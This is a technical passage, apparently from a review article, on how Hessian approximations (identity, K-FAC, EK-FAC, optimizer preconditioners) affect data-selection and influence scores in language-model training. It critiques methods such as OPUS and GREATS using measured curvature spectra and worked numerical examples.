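The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so storing it requires further assumptions. The usual one is that entries for pairs of weights in different layers are zero, which leaves one block per layer. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.36 million weights. The table shows what each approximation stores for that layer, at four bytes per number.

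| Approximation | Numbers stored | Memory | Assumption within the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the identity | 1 | 4 bytes | Equal curvature in every direction |
| Diagonal | 2.36 million | 9 MB | No curvature links two weights |
| K-FAC | 10.0 million | 40 MB | Inputs and output gradients are independent |
| EK-FAC | 12.4 million | 50 MB | K-FAC has the right eigenvectors |
| Full block | 5.6 trillion | 22 TB | None |

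K-FAC starts from the outer-product form of a layer's gradient, whose entries are a_j b_k. For the usual language-model loss, the Gauss–Newton entry linking weights (j, k) and (l, m) is the average of a_j a_l b_k b_m, with b computed for next words sampled from the model's own predictions. K-FAC replaces this average with a product of two averages:

average(a_j a_l) × average(b_k b_m)

The program then needs only a 768 × 768 matrix A of input products and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix S of output-gradient products. (For text, the usual version treats each token as a separate example.) The interaction between two training tokens in this layer becomes

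η² (aᵀAa′)(bᵀSb′)

This keeps the two-factor form that makes the ghost dot-product fast, which a general diagonal does not.

Second-order Shapley scores need the product of the curvature with the summed batch gradient G, which K-FAC approximates as AGS. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, computing AGS takes about 8% as many multiplications as training the layer, compared with about 60% for an exact Hessian-vector product on five validation examples. But estimating A and S from those five examples takes a further 44%, so K-FAC saves much only if the program reuses A and S for several steps. Greedy selection could compute one K-FAC product for each of the 16 candidates, which would take about 1.25 times as many multiplications as training the layer.

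K-FAC's independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Half of the validation tokens have a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 0). The other half have a = (0, 1) and b = (0, 2).

| Weight | Gauss–Newton curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

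In this example, K-FAC assigns the most curvature to a weight that has none, because input 1 and output gradient 2 are both large on average but never on the same token. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S, but replaces the products of their eigenvalues with the average squared gradient measured along each pair of eigenvectors. This makes it a diagonal approximation in rotated coordinates. An ordinary diagonal approximation would also be exact here, but not if the pattern involved mixtures of several inputs. EK-FAC is more accurate than K-FAC, but it loses the product shortcut because the measured values no longer split into two factors.

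Apart from the preliminary K-FAC trial for *Filter-then-Weight*, there is little direct evidence on whether these approximations improve the choice of data for a single update.

### What the identity means when the optimizer is Adam

For an optimizer that steps by −ηPg, with P frozen and symmetric, the first-order score of example i is η g_valᵀPg_i, and its interaction with example j is η² g_iᵀPHPg_j. If P equaled H^(−1/2), PHP would be the identity and the interaction would be exactly η² g_i·g_j, so ordinary gradient products would fully account for curvature even if H were far from the identity.

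"Replacing the Hessian with the identity" therefore depends on the coordinates. Adam's P is roughly a diagonal matrix with entries 1/√v, where v is the running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Three simple penalties correspond to three assumptions about H:

| Interaction used | Assumed H | Assumed curvature of a parameter under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| η² g_iᵀP²g_j | I | The same for every parameter |
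| η² g_iᵀPg_j | P⁻¹ | Proportional to √v |
| η² g_i·g_j | P⁻² | Proportional to v |

The approximation in the middle row is the identity in rescaled coordinates. Dividing each parameter by the square root of its entry in P turns Adam's step into a plain gradient step. An identity Hessian in those coordinates is P⁻¹ in the original ones.

In the worked example, the Hessian has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Suppose the optimizer uses P = H^(−1/2). Leaving out the factor η², the true interaction is 16 between two copies of example 1 and 1,089 between two copies of example 3. Setting H = I while leaving P unchanged gives 1.6, which is ten times too small, and 10,890, which is ten times too large. The ordinary gradient products equal the true interactions in both cases.

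Adam's P is not exactly H^(−1/2), but there is reason to expect some resemblance, because the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix and Adam's v are both averages of squared gradients, apart from a scale factor. However, Adam's average comes from training batches with their real next words and ignores links between parameters. If the resemblance holds, unscaled gradient products are a better penalty under Adam than products of Adam's updates. *Filter-then-Weight*, by Wang and colleagues, considers both penalties and treats them as equally fast, because a program can apply P² to one gradient in each pair instead of rescaling both. But the rescaled gradient is generally not an outer product, so the ghost dot-product no longer applies directly.

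P = I and H = I are separate assumptions, and existing methods combine them in different ways:

| Method | Preconditioner | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, basic form | I | 0 |
| *GREATS* | I | I |
| Second-order In-Run Data Shapley | I | Exact |
| In-Run Data Shapley for Adam | Adam's | 0 |
| *OPUS* | AdamW's or Muon's | I |

### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* scores an example by η times the dot product of the validation gradient with the example's Adam update. That update is m/(√v + ε), where m is a running average of gradients and ε is a small constant. To make the update linear in the current gradient, the method expands 1/(√v + ε) around the previous step's v, then drops every product that contains the current gradient more than once. The remaining score is

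η g_val·(c₁ m_{t−1}/A_t) + η g_val·(c₂ g_i/A_t)

where A_t is √v_{t−1} + ε, the divisions are entry by entry, and c₁ and c₂ are constants set by Adam's averaging rates. The dropped products include the whole correction to v, so the second part is simply η g_valᵀPg_i with P frozen at its previous value.

The first part comes from momentum and is the same for every example in the batch, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But if all 16 scores include it, their total counts the momentum 16 times. The scores then no longer add up to the gain, violating one of Shapley's four properties.

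The method slows training only slightly. With it, GPT-2 small trained at 87.85 examples per second, compared with 92.41 without scoring and 25.58 with a separate Adam update for each example. Peak memory barely changed.

How far its scores differ from those that assume plain gradient descent depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from retraining, plain descent against Adam | 0.058 |
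| Figure in the abstract | 0.11 |
| Plain-descent scores against measured effects of Adam steps | 0.84 |
| Adam scores against measured effects of Adam steps | 0.999 |

The abstract gives 0.11 as the correlation between plain-descent scores and true contributions under Adam, but that number probably comes from a plot comparing scores from two separate training runs. For the comparison within a single run, the introduction reports 0.74 and the results report 0.84. Either value suggests that assuming plain descent loses some accuracy, but much less than 0.11 implies. If 0.11 does come from separate runs, it is also hard to interpret without a repeat under the same optimizer, because noisy scores would correlate poorly across runs anyway.

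The frozen preconditioner is least accurate early in training. Over the first ten steps, the fast scores correlated at 0.75 with the exact Adam scores, compared with 0.98 in the main test.

In a test of tracing text to its source, the Adam scores ranked the original passage about 3rd out of roughly 1,000 when the validation text was a lightly edited copy, and about 69th when it shared only the topic. The plain-descent scores ranked it about 166th and 233rd in those two cases. The difference is large, but the plain-descent baseline is surprisingly weak. Plain-descent scores did far better at the same task in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, even though that model was also trained with AdamW.

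The pruning results don't settle the matter either. A sentiment classifier trained with AdamW reached 88.8% accuracy after the 10% of examples with the lowest scores were removed, compared with 87.0% after random removal. The experiment used the plain-descent scores to prune data only for a model trained by plain descent with momentum, not for one trained with Adam. Their advantage over random removal was larger, at 2.6 points.

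### How *OPUS* scores data

*OPUS* adds a penalty for overlap. For AdamW, Wang and colleagues freeze v at its previous value, which gives the diagonal P already described. Muon works on whole weight matrices, averaging a layer's gradients into a matrix M and then setting all of M's singular values to approximately 1, so the update moves by similar amounts in all the directions M contains. *OPUS* treats this operation as multiplication by a matrix S_t that is fixed during each step, so the layer's P is a multiple of S_t. Muon handles only the matrices inside the transformer blocks, and AdamW handles the remaining parameters.

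Writing u_i = Pg_i, the score of candidate i, given the examples already chosen, is

η u_i·g_val − η² u_i·Σ_j u_j

*OPUS* corrects the assumption that P = I but, like *GREATS*, still uses the identity in place of the Hessian H in the penalty. The interaction is therefore η² g_iᵀP²g_j when P is symmetric.

The score also leaves out momentum. This is justified at first order, because earlier gradients shift the parameters equally whatever the program selects. At second order, a candidate also interacts with the momentum step, and this interaction differs between candidates. In the GPT-2 runs with AdamW, the current batch had only a fifth of the weight in the running average, so the omitted interaction could be larger than the interactions within the batch.

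The scale of the quadratic correction is also doubtful. With H = I, the correction for a whole update is half the update's squared length. An AdamW step that moved every parameter of GPT-2 small by 3 × 10⁻⁴ would have a correction of more than 5, which exceeds the trained model's entire loss of less than 4. The unscaled identity could easily be too strong under Adam, even though it has almost no effect on selection under plain gradient descent.

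*OPUS* draws each example with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), with τ = 0.9, rather than always taking the highest score. If the scores accurately predicted the gain from one example, they would be far smaller than 0.9, and every candidate would have nearly the same chance of being drawn. So either the program rescales the scores first, or they are far from accurate predictions of the gain.

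The 4.7% overhead is for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The run took 2,083 minutes, compared with 1,985 for random selection. The extra 98 minutes are 4.7% of the longer run and 4.9% of the shorter one. Direct scoring would have made training more than 3.5 times slower. Part of the saving comes from scoring only 512 of each passage's 6,144 tokens, although training uses all of them.

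### What *OPUS* achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The table gives average percent accuracy on ten benchmarks and includes a random run on twice as many tokens for reference.

| Model and optimizer | Random | *GREATS* | *OPUS* | Random, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
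| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 39.25 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

*OPUS* did best at 30 billion tokens in all four settings, and *GREATS* did worse than random selection in three of them. Both methods set H = I, so the comparison provides no evidence about the Hessian. It supports using the optimizer's P, though *OPUS* also samples differently from *GREATS*.

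The averages are less solid than they look. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, *OPUS* scored 48.08% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of what pronouns refer to, while random selection scored 36.54%. Leaving that benchmark out changes the comparison between variants:

| GPT-2 XL, Muon | All ten benchmarks | Without Winograd |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| *OPUS*, always taking the highest score | 40.49 | 40.92 |
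| *OPUS*, ordinary validation text | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| *OPUS*, standard version | 41.75 | 41.05 |

Without Winograd, the standard version's gain over random selection falls from 1.46 points to 0.34. Wang and colleagues conclude that taking the highest scores "buys almost nothing" and that sampling provides most of the gain, but the two methods differ by only 0.13 points when Winograd is excluded. The standard version uses validation text chosen for its similarity to the benchmarks, which could have given it an unfair advantage. However, the version with ordinary validation text still beats random selection by about 0.7 points without Winograd, a larger gain than the standard version's.

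Other results are stronger. With GPT-2 Large and AdamW, *OPUS* beat random selection on nine of the ten benchmarks. With GPT-2 XL and Muon, it averaged 3.26 on held-out text from ten subject areas, compared with 3.37 for random selection and 3.40 for *GREATS*, where lower is better. The paper labels these values perplexity, but they look like losses. On FineWeb-Edu, a version of the collection filtered for educational text, GPT-2 XL trained with *OPUS* needed about 17 billion tokens to match the validation loss that random selection reached with 60 billion.

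The published ablations vary the sampling, validation text, number of candidates and random projection. They don't replace the identity in the penalty with another matrix, or remove the penalty, so the contribution of the second-order term remains unknown.

### Scoring with a different optimizer's preconditioner

If matching the optimizer explains the success of *OPUS*, Muon's preconditioner should give the best scores for a model trained with Muon. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) tested this on models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. AdamW's preconditioner gave the best selection even for models trained with Muon.

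Their explanation is that selection needs scores that differ between candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, keeping the top half raises the expected one-step gain by about 0.8σ. σ can become very small with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each entry in a mixture of momentum and the current gradient. Momentum usually determines the sign, so different candidates lead to nearly the same update and score. AdamW, by contrast, keeps the differences in size between gradients.

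This argument addresses how much a given optimizer could gain from selection. It explains less well why scores for one optimizer should suit another, since a wide spread is useful only if the scores predict the gain of the actual step. Alternatively, a fixed matrix may describe Muon's step poorly, so that AdamW's simpler rescaling gives a better ranking even though it belongs to the wrong optimizer. The theory leaves terms of order η² in the remainder, so it doesn't determine which matrix should stand in for H.

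Fan and colleagues set H = I for all five optimizers they study, including Sophia. This is hard to justify for Sophia, which divides each gradient by an estimate h of the Hessian's diagonal, subject to a lower limit. The program already uses h to compute P, but the overlap penalty still assumes equal curvature in every direction. If h were accurate and the limit inactive, P would be proportional to H⁻¹, and the correct interaction would be proportional to g_iᵀPg_j, not the g_iᵀP²g_j that H = I gives. Sophia's h describes the training loss, not the validation loss, but using it in the penalty would require no new curvature estimates.

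## How far a network's Hessian is from the identity

How much an identity Hessian distorts an example's score depends on how much curvature varies between directions and on which directions the gradients point in. Researchers have measured both in language models.

### When a multiple of the identity is accurate

Let e_k be the eigenvectors of H, each of length 1, and λ_k their eigenvalues. For any two gradients u and v,

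uᵀHv = Σ_k λ_k (u·e_k)(v·e_k)

Replacing H with cI puts the same number c in place of every λ_k, which causes an error of

Σ_k (c − λ_k)(u·e_k)(v·e_k)

The error is small if all the eigenvalues are close to c, or if u and v have components only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to c. Errors in different directions may also cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

Replacing the Hessian with a multiple of the identity is least reliable for pairs of gradients that are nearly orthogonal. With the Hessian from the worked example, which has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the gradients u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −0.9) have a dot product of 0.1, but uᵀHv is 9.91. The multiple c would have to be about 99 for this pair, roughly ten times the largest eigenvalue.

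One natural choice of c is the mean eigenvalue, tr(H)/d for a model with d parameters, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between the entries of cI and H. Another is the curvature along a gradient g, gᵀHg/|g|², which makes the second-order term exact for a step along g. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues write this curvature as a weighted mean of the eigenvalues in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). Each eigenvalue λ_k has weight (g·e_k)², where e_k is its unit eigenvector. The curvature along g therefore can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it equals tr(H)/d if g has equal components along all the eigenvectors.

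In the worked example, the mean eigenvalue is 5.05. The curvature is 9.90 along the validation gradient (10, 1) but only 0.65 along the summed batch gradient (8, 33). Ranking example 3 above the duplicate requires c to be at least 8.75. Only the curvature along the validation gradient is large enough, because the duplicate's gradient happens to point in the same steep direction.

### Measured spectra

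Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessian eigenvalues of very small networks in 2016 and 2017. Most were near zero, a few were large outliers, and some were small and negative. Ghorbani, Papyan and their colleagues then studied larger image classifiers and found roughly as many outliers as classes.

For larger models, researchers use the Lanczos method, which starts from a random vector, multiplies by H repeatedly, and returns a short list of eigenvalues with an estimate of how many true eigenvalues each one represents. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give a rule of thumb that m multiplications resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Granziol could not go beyond about ten multiplications on a 70-billion-parameter model, because rounding errors produced spurious eigenvalues. By the 1/m² rule, "near zero" in a spectrum from ten multiplications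 means below about 1% of the largest eigenvalue.

Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 multiplications, each over 10 million tokens, on a model with 168 million parameters. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. In runs with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 passages, they found the largest eigenvalues concentrated in particular kinds of parameters.

| Part of the spectrum | Where its eigenvectors lie |
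|---|---|
| Steep head, batches of 1 and 64 | Mostly the output layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for each token |
| Extreme outliers, batches of 1,024 | The first matrix of the feed-forward layers |
| Long tail | All types of layer, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters |

The head has about 8,192 eigenvalues, the size of the model's vocabulary, which is 0.005% of all directions. In the tail, the k-th eigenvalue falls roughly as k^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton matrix and k^(−0.65) for the full Hessian. Between the 100,000th and the 10-millionth eigenvalue, the curvature drops by a factor of about 80 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and about 20 for the full Hessian. No single c fits even the tail, which contains nearly all the directions.

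Meterez and colleagues found that the tail of the Hessian's spectrum has the same shape with and without Adam's rescaling. This counts against the idea that Adam's preconditioner P resembles H^(−1/2), which would let ordinary gradient products account for curvature. If P were H^(−1/2), the rescaled Hessian would be H^(1/2), and the exponent of the tail would halve. Adam does more to even out the head of the spectrum, where the block of large output-layer eigenvalues disappears after rescaling with batches of 1,024.

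The identity also has no entries linking different layers. To measure how much this omits, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by a random vector, then repeated this for each of its 28 layers with the vector's entries for all other layers set to zero. Within each layer, the second result differed from the first by 94% on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.31. If every block of the Hessian had entries of similar size, these figures would be about 98% and 0.19, so the links within a layer are only modestly stronger than the links between layers.

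The same test on a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model gave a difference of 121% and a cosine similarity of almost zero. Together, these figures imply that the layer's own part is about 0.7 times as long as the full result. With a random vector and exact products, a part that large should give a clearly positive similarity, so numerical noise probably explains some of this model's result.

Estimates of negative curvature disagree. Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints and found that, after the first phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. Both groups measured the Hessian in Adam's rescaled coordinates. Meterez and colleagues suspect that neurons that almost never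 activate cause the large negative eigenvalues. Adam's running average of these neurons' squared gradients shrinks towards zero, so dividing by its square root inflates any curvature in those directions. If that is right, the extreme values come more from Adam's rescaling than from the loss.

Cai and colleagues point out that a Hessian computed from a small sample has, on average, a lower smallest eigenvalue than the Hessian of the full distribution. By the same reasoning, its largest eigenvalue is higher. *GREATS* uses 5 to 16 validation examples, so its validation Hessian is probably further from a multiple of the identity than these spectra suggest.

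### How gradients line up with steep directions

A wide spectrum would not matter if all the gradients pointed in directions of similar curvature. Meterez and colleagues tested whether they do by starting the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector. For the Gauss–Newton matrix in Adam's coordinates, they divided the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector e_k by its eigenvalue λ_k. This ratio fell only as k^(−0.1) to k^(−0.2) over the part of the tail they could resolve. So the squared component is nearly proportional to the curvature there, and a direction with 100 times the curvature has at least 100 times the squared component.

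But there are far more flat directions than steep ones. If we group the eigenvectors by rank into tenfold bands, such as the 100,000th to the millionth and the millionth to the 10-millionth, these exponents imply that each band has 70% to 87% as much of the gradient's squared length as the band before it. The gradient is spread over many orders of magnitude of curvature, so the second condition for cI fails too.

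Suppose the same pattern held over the whole spectrum of GPT-2 small, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/k and the gradient's squared component along the k-th eigenvector proportional to k^(−1.1). The 100 steepest directions would then account for about 47% of the gradient's squared length but more than 99% of gᵀHg. Dot products between gradients would depend on millions of directions that hardly affect the true second-order term.

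Meterez and colleagues measured the gradient of the average loss, and a single example's gradient need not follow the same pattern.

### The edge of stability

Whether any multiple cI of the identity approximates the Hessian well depends on the shape of the Hessian's spectrum, and a sensible value of c depends on the spectrum's scale. For plain gradient descent on the full training set, the learning rate η gives an estimate of that scale. If the loss is quadratic, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the eigenvector e_k by 1 − ηλ_k. When λ_k is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum along e_k and leaves the parameters farther from it than before.

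Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training usually settles at this limit, called the edge of stability, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the quadratic term is then as large as the first-order gain, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends at about the same loss on the other side.

The GPT-2 runs used a learning rate η of 6 × 10⁻⁴, so 2/η is about 3,333. The identity has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so along a direction with curvature 2/η it would understate the interaction between two copies of an example by a factor of about 3,333. The table compares possible values of c for 124 million parameters, using the pattern extrapolated above and a largest eigenvalue of 3,333.

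| Choice of c | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean eigenvalue | 0.0005 |
| Identity, as in *GREATS* | 1 |
| Curvature along the gradient | 580 |
| 1/η, as in *Filter-then-Weight* | 1,667 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 3,333 |

The mean eigenvalue and the curvature along the gradient differ by a factor of about a million. The pattern fits only the tail of one model, so these values are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but errors in the details could not explain so large a gap. Direct measurements support the higher value. Kalra and colleagues found that in small image classifiers trained by gradient descent, the curvature along the update rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. The penalty in *Filter-then-Weight* is half this limiting curvature, so its scale is reasonable for the steepest directions but far too strong for almost all the others.

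A developer can measure a suitable c. Kalra and colleagues increase the learning rate until the step raises the loss, then use 2 divided by that critical learning rate as the curvature along the update. This takes five or six forward passes. They also apply the method to one loss while the model trains on another, as in data attribution. When they fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, mixing in more of the original pretraining data lowered the curvature of the pretraining loss along the updates.

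### Small batches, Adam and Muon

With random batches, the curvature varies from step to step, and training can become unstable well before the largest eigenvalue reaches 2/η. For example, if the learning rate is 1 and each batch has a curvature of 0 or 3 with equal probability, the average curvature is 1.5. This is below the limit of 2, so full-batch training would converge. But a random batch multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 or −2, so the average squared distance grows by a factor of 2.5 at each step.

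For small batches, 2/η is therefore an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue rather than an estimate of it. Cai and colleagues tested how close training was to instability by freezing the local quadratic model and simulating training on it at different learning rates. For their smallest language model, with batches of 512 and 1,024 passages, the simulations became unstable near the learning rate used in the actual training run. With batches of 256, training was at the edge of stability for less of the run, and below a threshold batch size the simulations stayed stable at every learning rate tried.

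Meterez and colleagues, who varied the batch size as well as the learning rate, found instead that training was within a factor of two of the boundary even with one passage per batch. With small batches, the limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, a sign that noise was causing the instability. They attribute the disagreement partly to Cai and colleagues' simulations, which ran for at most 50 steps and so processed few tokens when batches were small. Whichever finding is right, a GPT-2 run with batches of 16 need not have an eigenvalue near 3,333.

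Adam changes the limit in two ways. It applies to the Hessian in Adam's rescaled coordinates, and momentum raises it, because averaging successive gradients damps a bounce that reverses direction at every step. Kalra and colleagues give the limit as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and β₁ is the fraction of the running average that Adam keeps at each step. With η = 6 × 10⁻⁴, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, it is about 63,300. This value limits the curvature in rescaled coordinates and doesn't determine the eigenvalues of the original Hessian.

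*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement closer to what attribution needs. For Muon without momentum, it compares the size of the curvature correction with the first-order gain of the whole update. In a model with 130 million parameters, the correction grew until it roughly cancelled the first-order gain, leaving an expected change in loss near zero at each step. The paper also proves that at a constant learning rate, the correction cannot stay below the first-order gain by a fixed margin indefinitely, provided the gradients do not fade too fast. Otherwise the loss would eventually fall below its minimum possible value. When the correction nearly cancels the gain, adding up first-order scores would greatly overstate how much the data had helped.

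The second-order expansion can still be accurate under these conditions if it uses the right matrix. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic model built from the Gauss–Newton matrix and continued training on that model. From a checkpoint 90% of the way through a run with a batch size of 64, the model predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for about 3,800 steps. From checkpoints in the first half of that run, it stayed within 10% for at most about 140 steps.

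### The gradient noise scale

Another field has already tested the assumption that H is a multiple of the identity. Developers of large models want to know the critical batch size, beyond which adding examples to a batch brings little further benefit. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate it from the same second-order expansion. Let G be the average gradient over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. If the update uses the mean gradient of B random examples, its expected gain is

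η|G|² − ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The last term is the loss from noise. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the gain reaches half its maximum when B equals

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

This is the full form of the gradient noise scale. Setting H = cI gives the simple form, B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|², which needs no Hessian. The constant c cancels, so comparing the two forms tests only whether curvature is equal in all directions.

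The two forms are related by

B_noise / B_simple = [tr(HΣ)/tr(Σ)] ÷ [GᵀHG/|G|²]

The simple form is too low if the noise lies in steeper directions than the average gradient, and too high if it lies in flatter ones. With the Hessian from the worked example and a noise variance of 100 in each direction, an average gradient of (1, 10) gives 50.5 for the full form and 2.0 for the simple form. An average gradient of (10, 1) gives 1.0 for the full form and 2.0 for the simple form.

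McCandlish and colleagues expected the two forms to be correlated even where the assumption fails, but Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) see no clear reason for this in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They measured the critical batch size of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by restarting training from saved checkpoints with larger and larger batches. The largest batch that did not harm the loss after 2 billion tokens levelled off at around 4,096 documents. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend over training.

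Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, repeated the comparison over 433 training runs. The simple form was too low for language models and image generators, though by much less than Merrill and colleagues had found, and too high for image classifiers. Aach and colleagues defined the critical batch size as the point where larger batches waste 20% of the computation, while Merrill and colleagues used the largest batch from which the loss recovers, which will usually be bigger. With a limit of 50% instead of 20%, the gap for image classifiers nearly closed.

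Aach and colleagues suggest unequal curvature as one cause, and mention that it is known to arise in language models because a few words are very common and many are rare. Neither study computed the full form, and both used models trained with Adam, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The results show that the simple form can be badly wrong for language models, but not how much of the error comes from the Hessian.

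If curvature is responsible, the noise in language-model gradients must lie in steeper directions than the average gradient, which would affect the choice of c. For two unrelated examples drawn at random, the expected value of g_iᵀHg_j is GᵀHG, so setting c to the curvature along the average gradient gives the right penalty on average. For two copies of the same example, the expected value is GᵀHG + tr(HΣ), and tr(HΣ) is much larger than GᵀHG when the noise scale is around a thousand passages, as in the language models that Aach and colleagues trained. If the noise does lie in steeper directions, a value of c suited to unrelated examples would be too small for duplicates, which are the main reason for having a penalty.

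## What influence functions lose when they use the identity

Researchers have tested the identity mainly in influence functions, where it replaces the inverse of the training Hessian. These results don't necessarily apply to a single update, because an influence score depends on how much of an example's effect remains after later training, which a one-step expansion leaves out.

### The influence function formula

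Suppose the training loss is the average loss over N examples, and the model has reached a minimum of it. If example i gets a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, the minimum moves, and at the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

∇L_train(θ) + (ε/N) g_i = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H_train (dθ/dε) + g_i/N = 0, where H_train is the training Hessian. The minimum therefore moves by −H_train⁻¹g_i/N per unit of ε. Leaving the example out means setting ε to −1, which raises the validation loss by about

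(1/N) g_valᵀ H_train⁻¹ g_i

A positive score means the example was helpful. With the identity in place of the inverse Hessian, the score is g_val·g_i, up to a factor of 1/N that is the same for every example.

Using the inverse Hessian instead of the identity can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the training loss in the worked example had the same Hessian as the validation loss, with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal. The gradient products with g_val = (10, 1) are 40 for example 1 and 33 for example 3, but with the inverse Hessian the scores are 4 and 330. Example 1's score falls because its gradient lies in a steep direction, where training on the remaining data without it would leave the parameters in almost the same place.

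### From one update to a finished model

The same formula emerges from following an example's effect through training, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Suppose each step uses the average gradient of all N examples, so that example i contributes a push of −ηg_i/N every time. Each later step multiplies that push by (I − ηH_train). Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature λ, the multiplier is 1 − ηλ. If the curvature and the example's gradient stay constant for K steps, the pushes add up to −g_i/N times

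η[1 + (1 − ηλ) + … + (1 − ηλ)^(K−1)] = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^K)/λ

When ηλK is small, the total is close to ηK, so every flat direction gets about the same weight, as it would under a multiple of the identity. When ηλK is large and the steps are stable, the total is close to 1/λ, the weight the inverse Hessian gives. The table uses η = 0.01 and K = 1,000.

| Curvature λ | Total effect | Identity, scaled by ηK | Inverse Hessian | Damped inverse, 1/(λ + 0.1) |
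|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

The identity gives steep directions up to 100 times too much weight here, and the plain inverse gives the flattest direction about 100 times too much. The last column shows the result of damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Bae and colleagues derive a suitable constant, 1/(ηK), from the training run, and it equals 0.1 here. With that constant, the damped inverse is roughly right for both steep and flat directions.

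Negative curvature doesn't fit this pattern. At λ = −1, each step enlarges the earlier pushes by 1%, and the total after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. The inverse Hessian gives −1, which is wrong in both size and sign. Real curvature is unlikely to stay constant for that long, but this mismatch is one reason most influence methods use the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues with the usual losses.

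For a single step (K = 1), the formula gives exactly η and doesn't depend on the training Hessian, so the gradient product is the correct first-order score. Experiments on influence functions therefore measure the error from ignoring later training, not the error of the first-order term in a one-step expansion.

LiSSA, an older method for computing the inverse Hessian's product with a gradient, sums a truncated series of the same form. With one term, the result is a multiple of the gradient, as it is with the identity, and adding terms gradually moves it towards the product with the inverse. Arnoldi influence functions, which Schioppa and colleagues proposed in 2022, keep only the Hessian's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and divide the gradient's component along each by its eigenvalue. This removes the excess weight that the identity gives to steep directions, but it discards the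 flat directions, where an example's effect lasts longest. In the worked example, keeping only the steepest direction would give example 3 a score of zero.

### Predicting the results of retraining

Retraining without some of the data is the most direct test of an influence score. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from 1,617 images. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models on each half, to average out the randomness of training. They predicted the effect of each half by adding up its examples' scores, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodelling score (LDS).

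More faithful approximations generally had higher scores. The full Hessian did best, slightly ahead of the Gauss–Newton matrix, followed by Gauss–Newton with one block per layer, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Hong and colleagues didn't test the identity, but it is cruder than any of these, so it would probably do worse still.

They also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the matrix and to the total loss of LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC. These are the shares for a network with eight layers:

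| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | LDS lost, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS lost, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Dropping links between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

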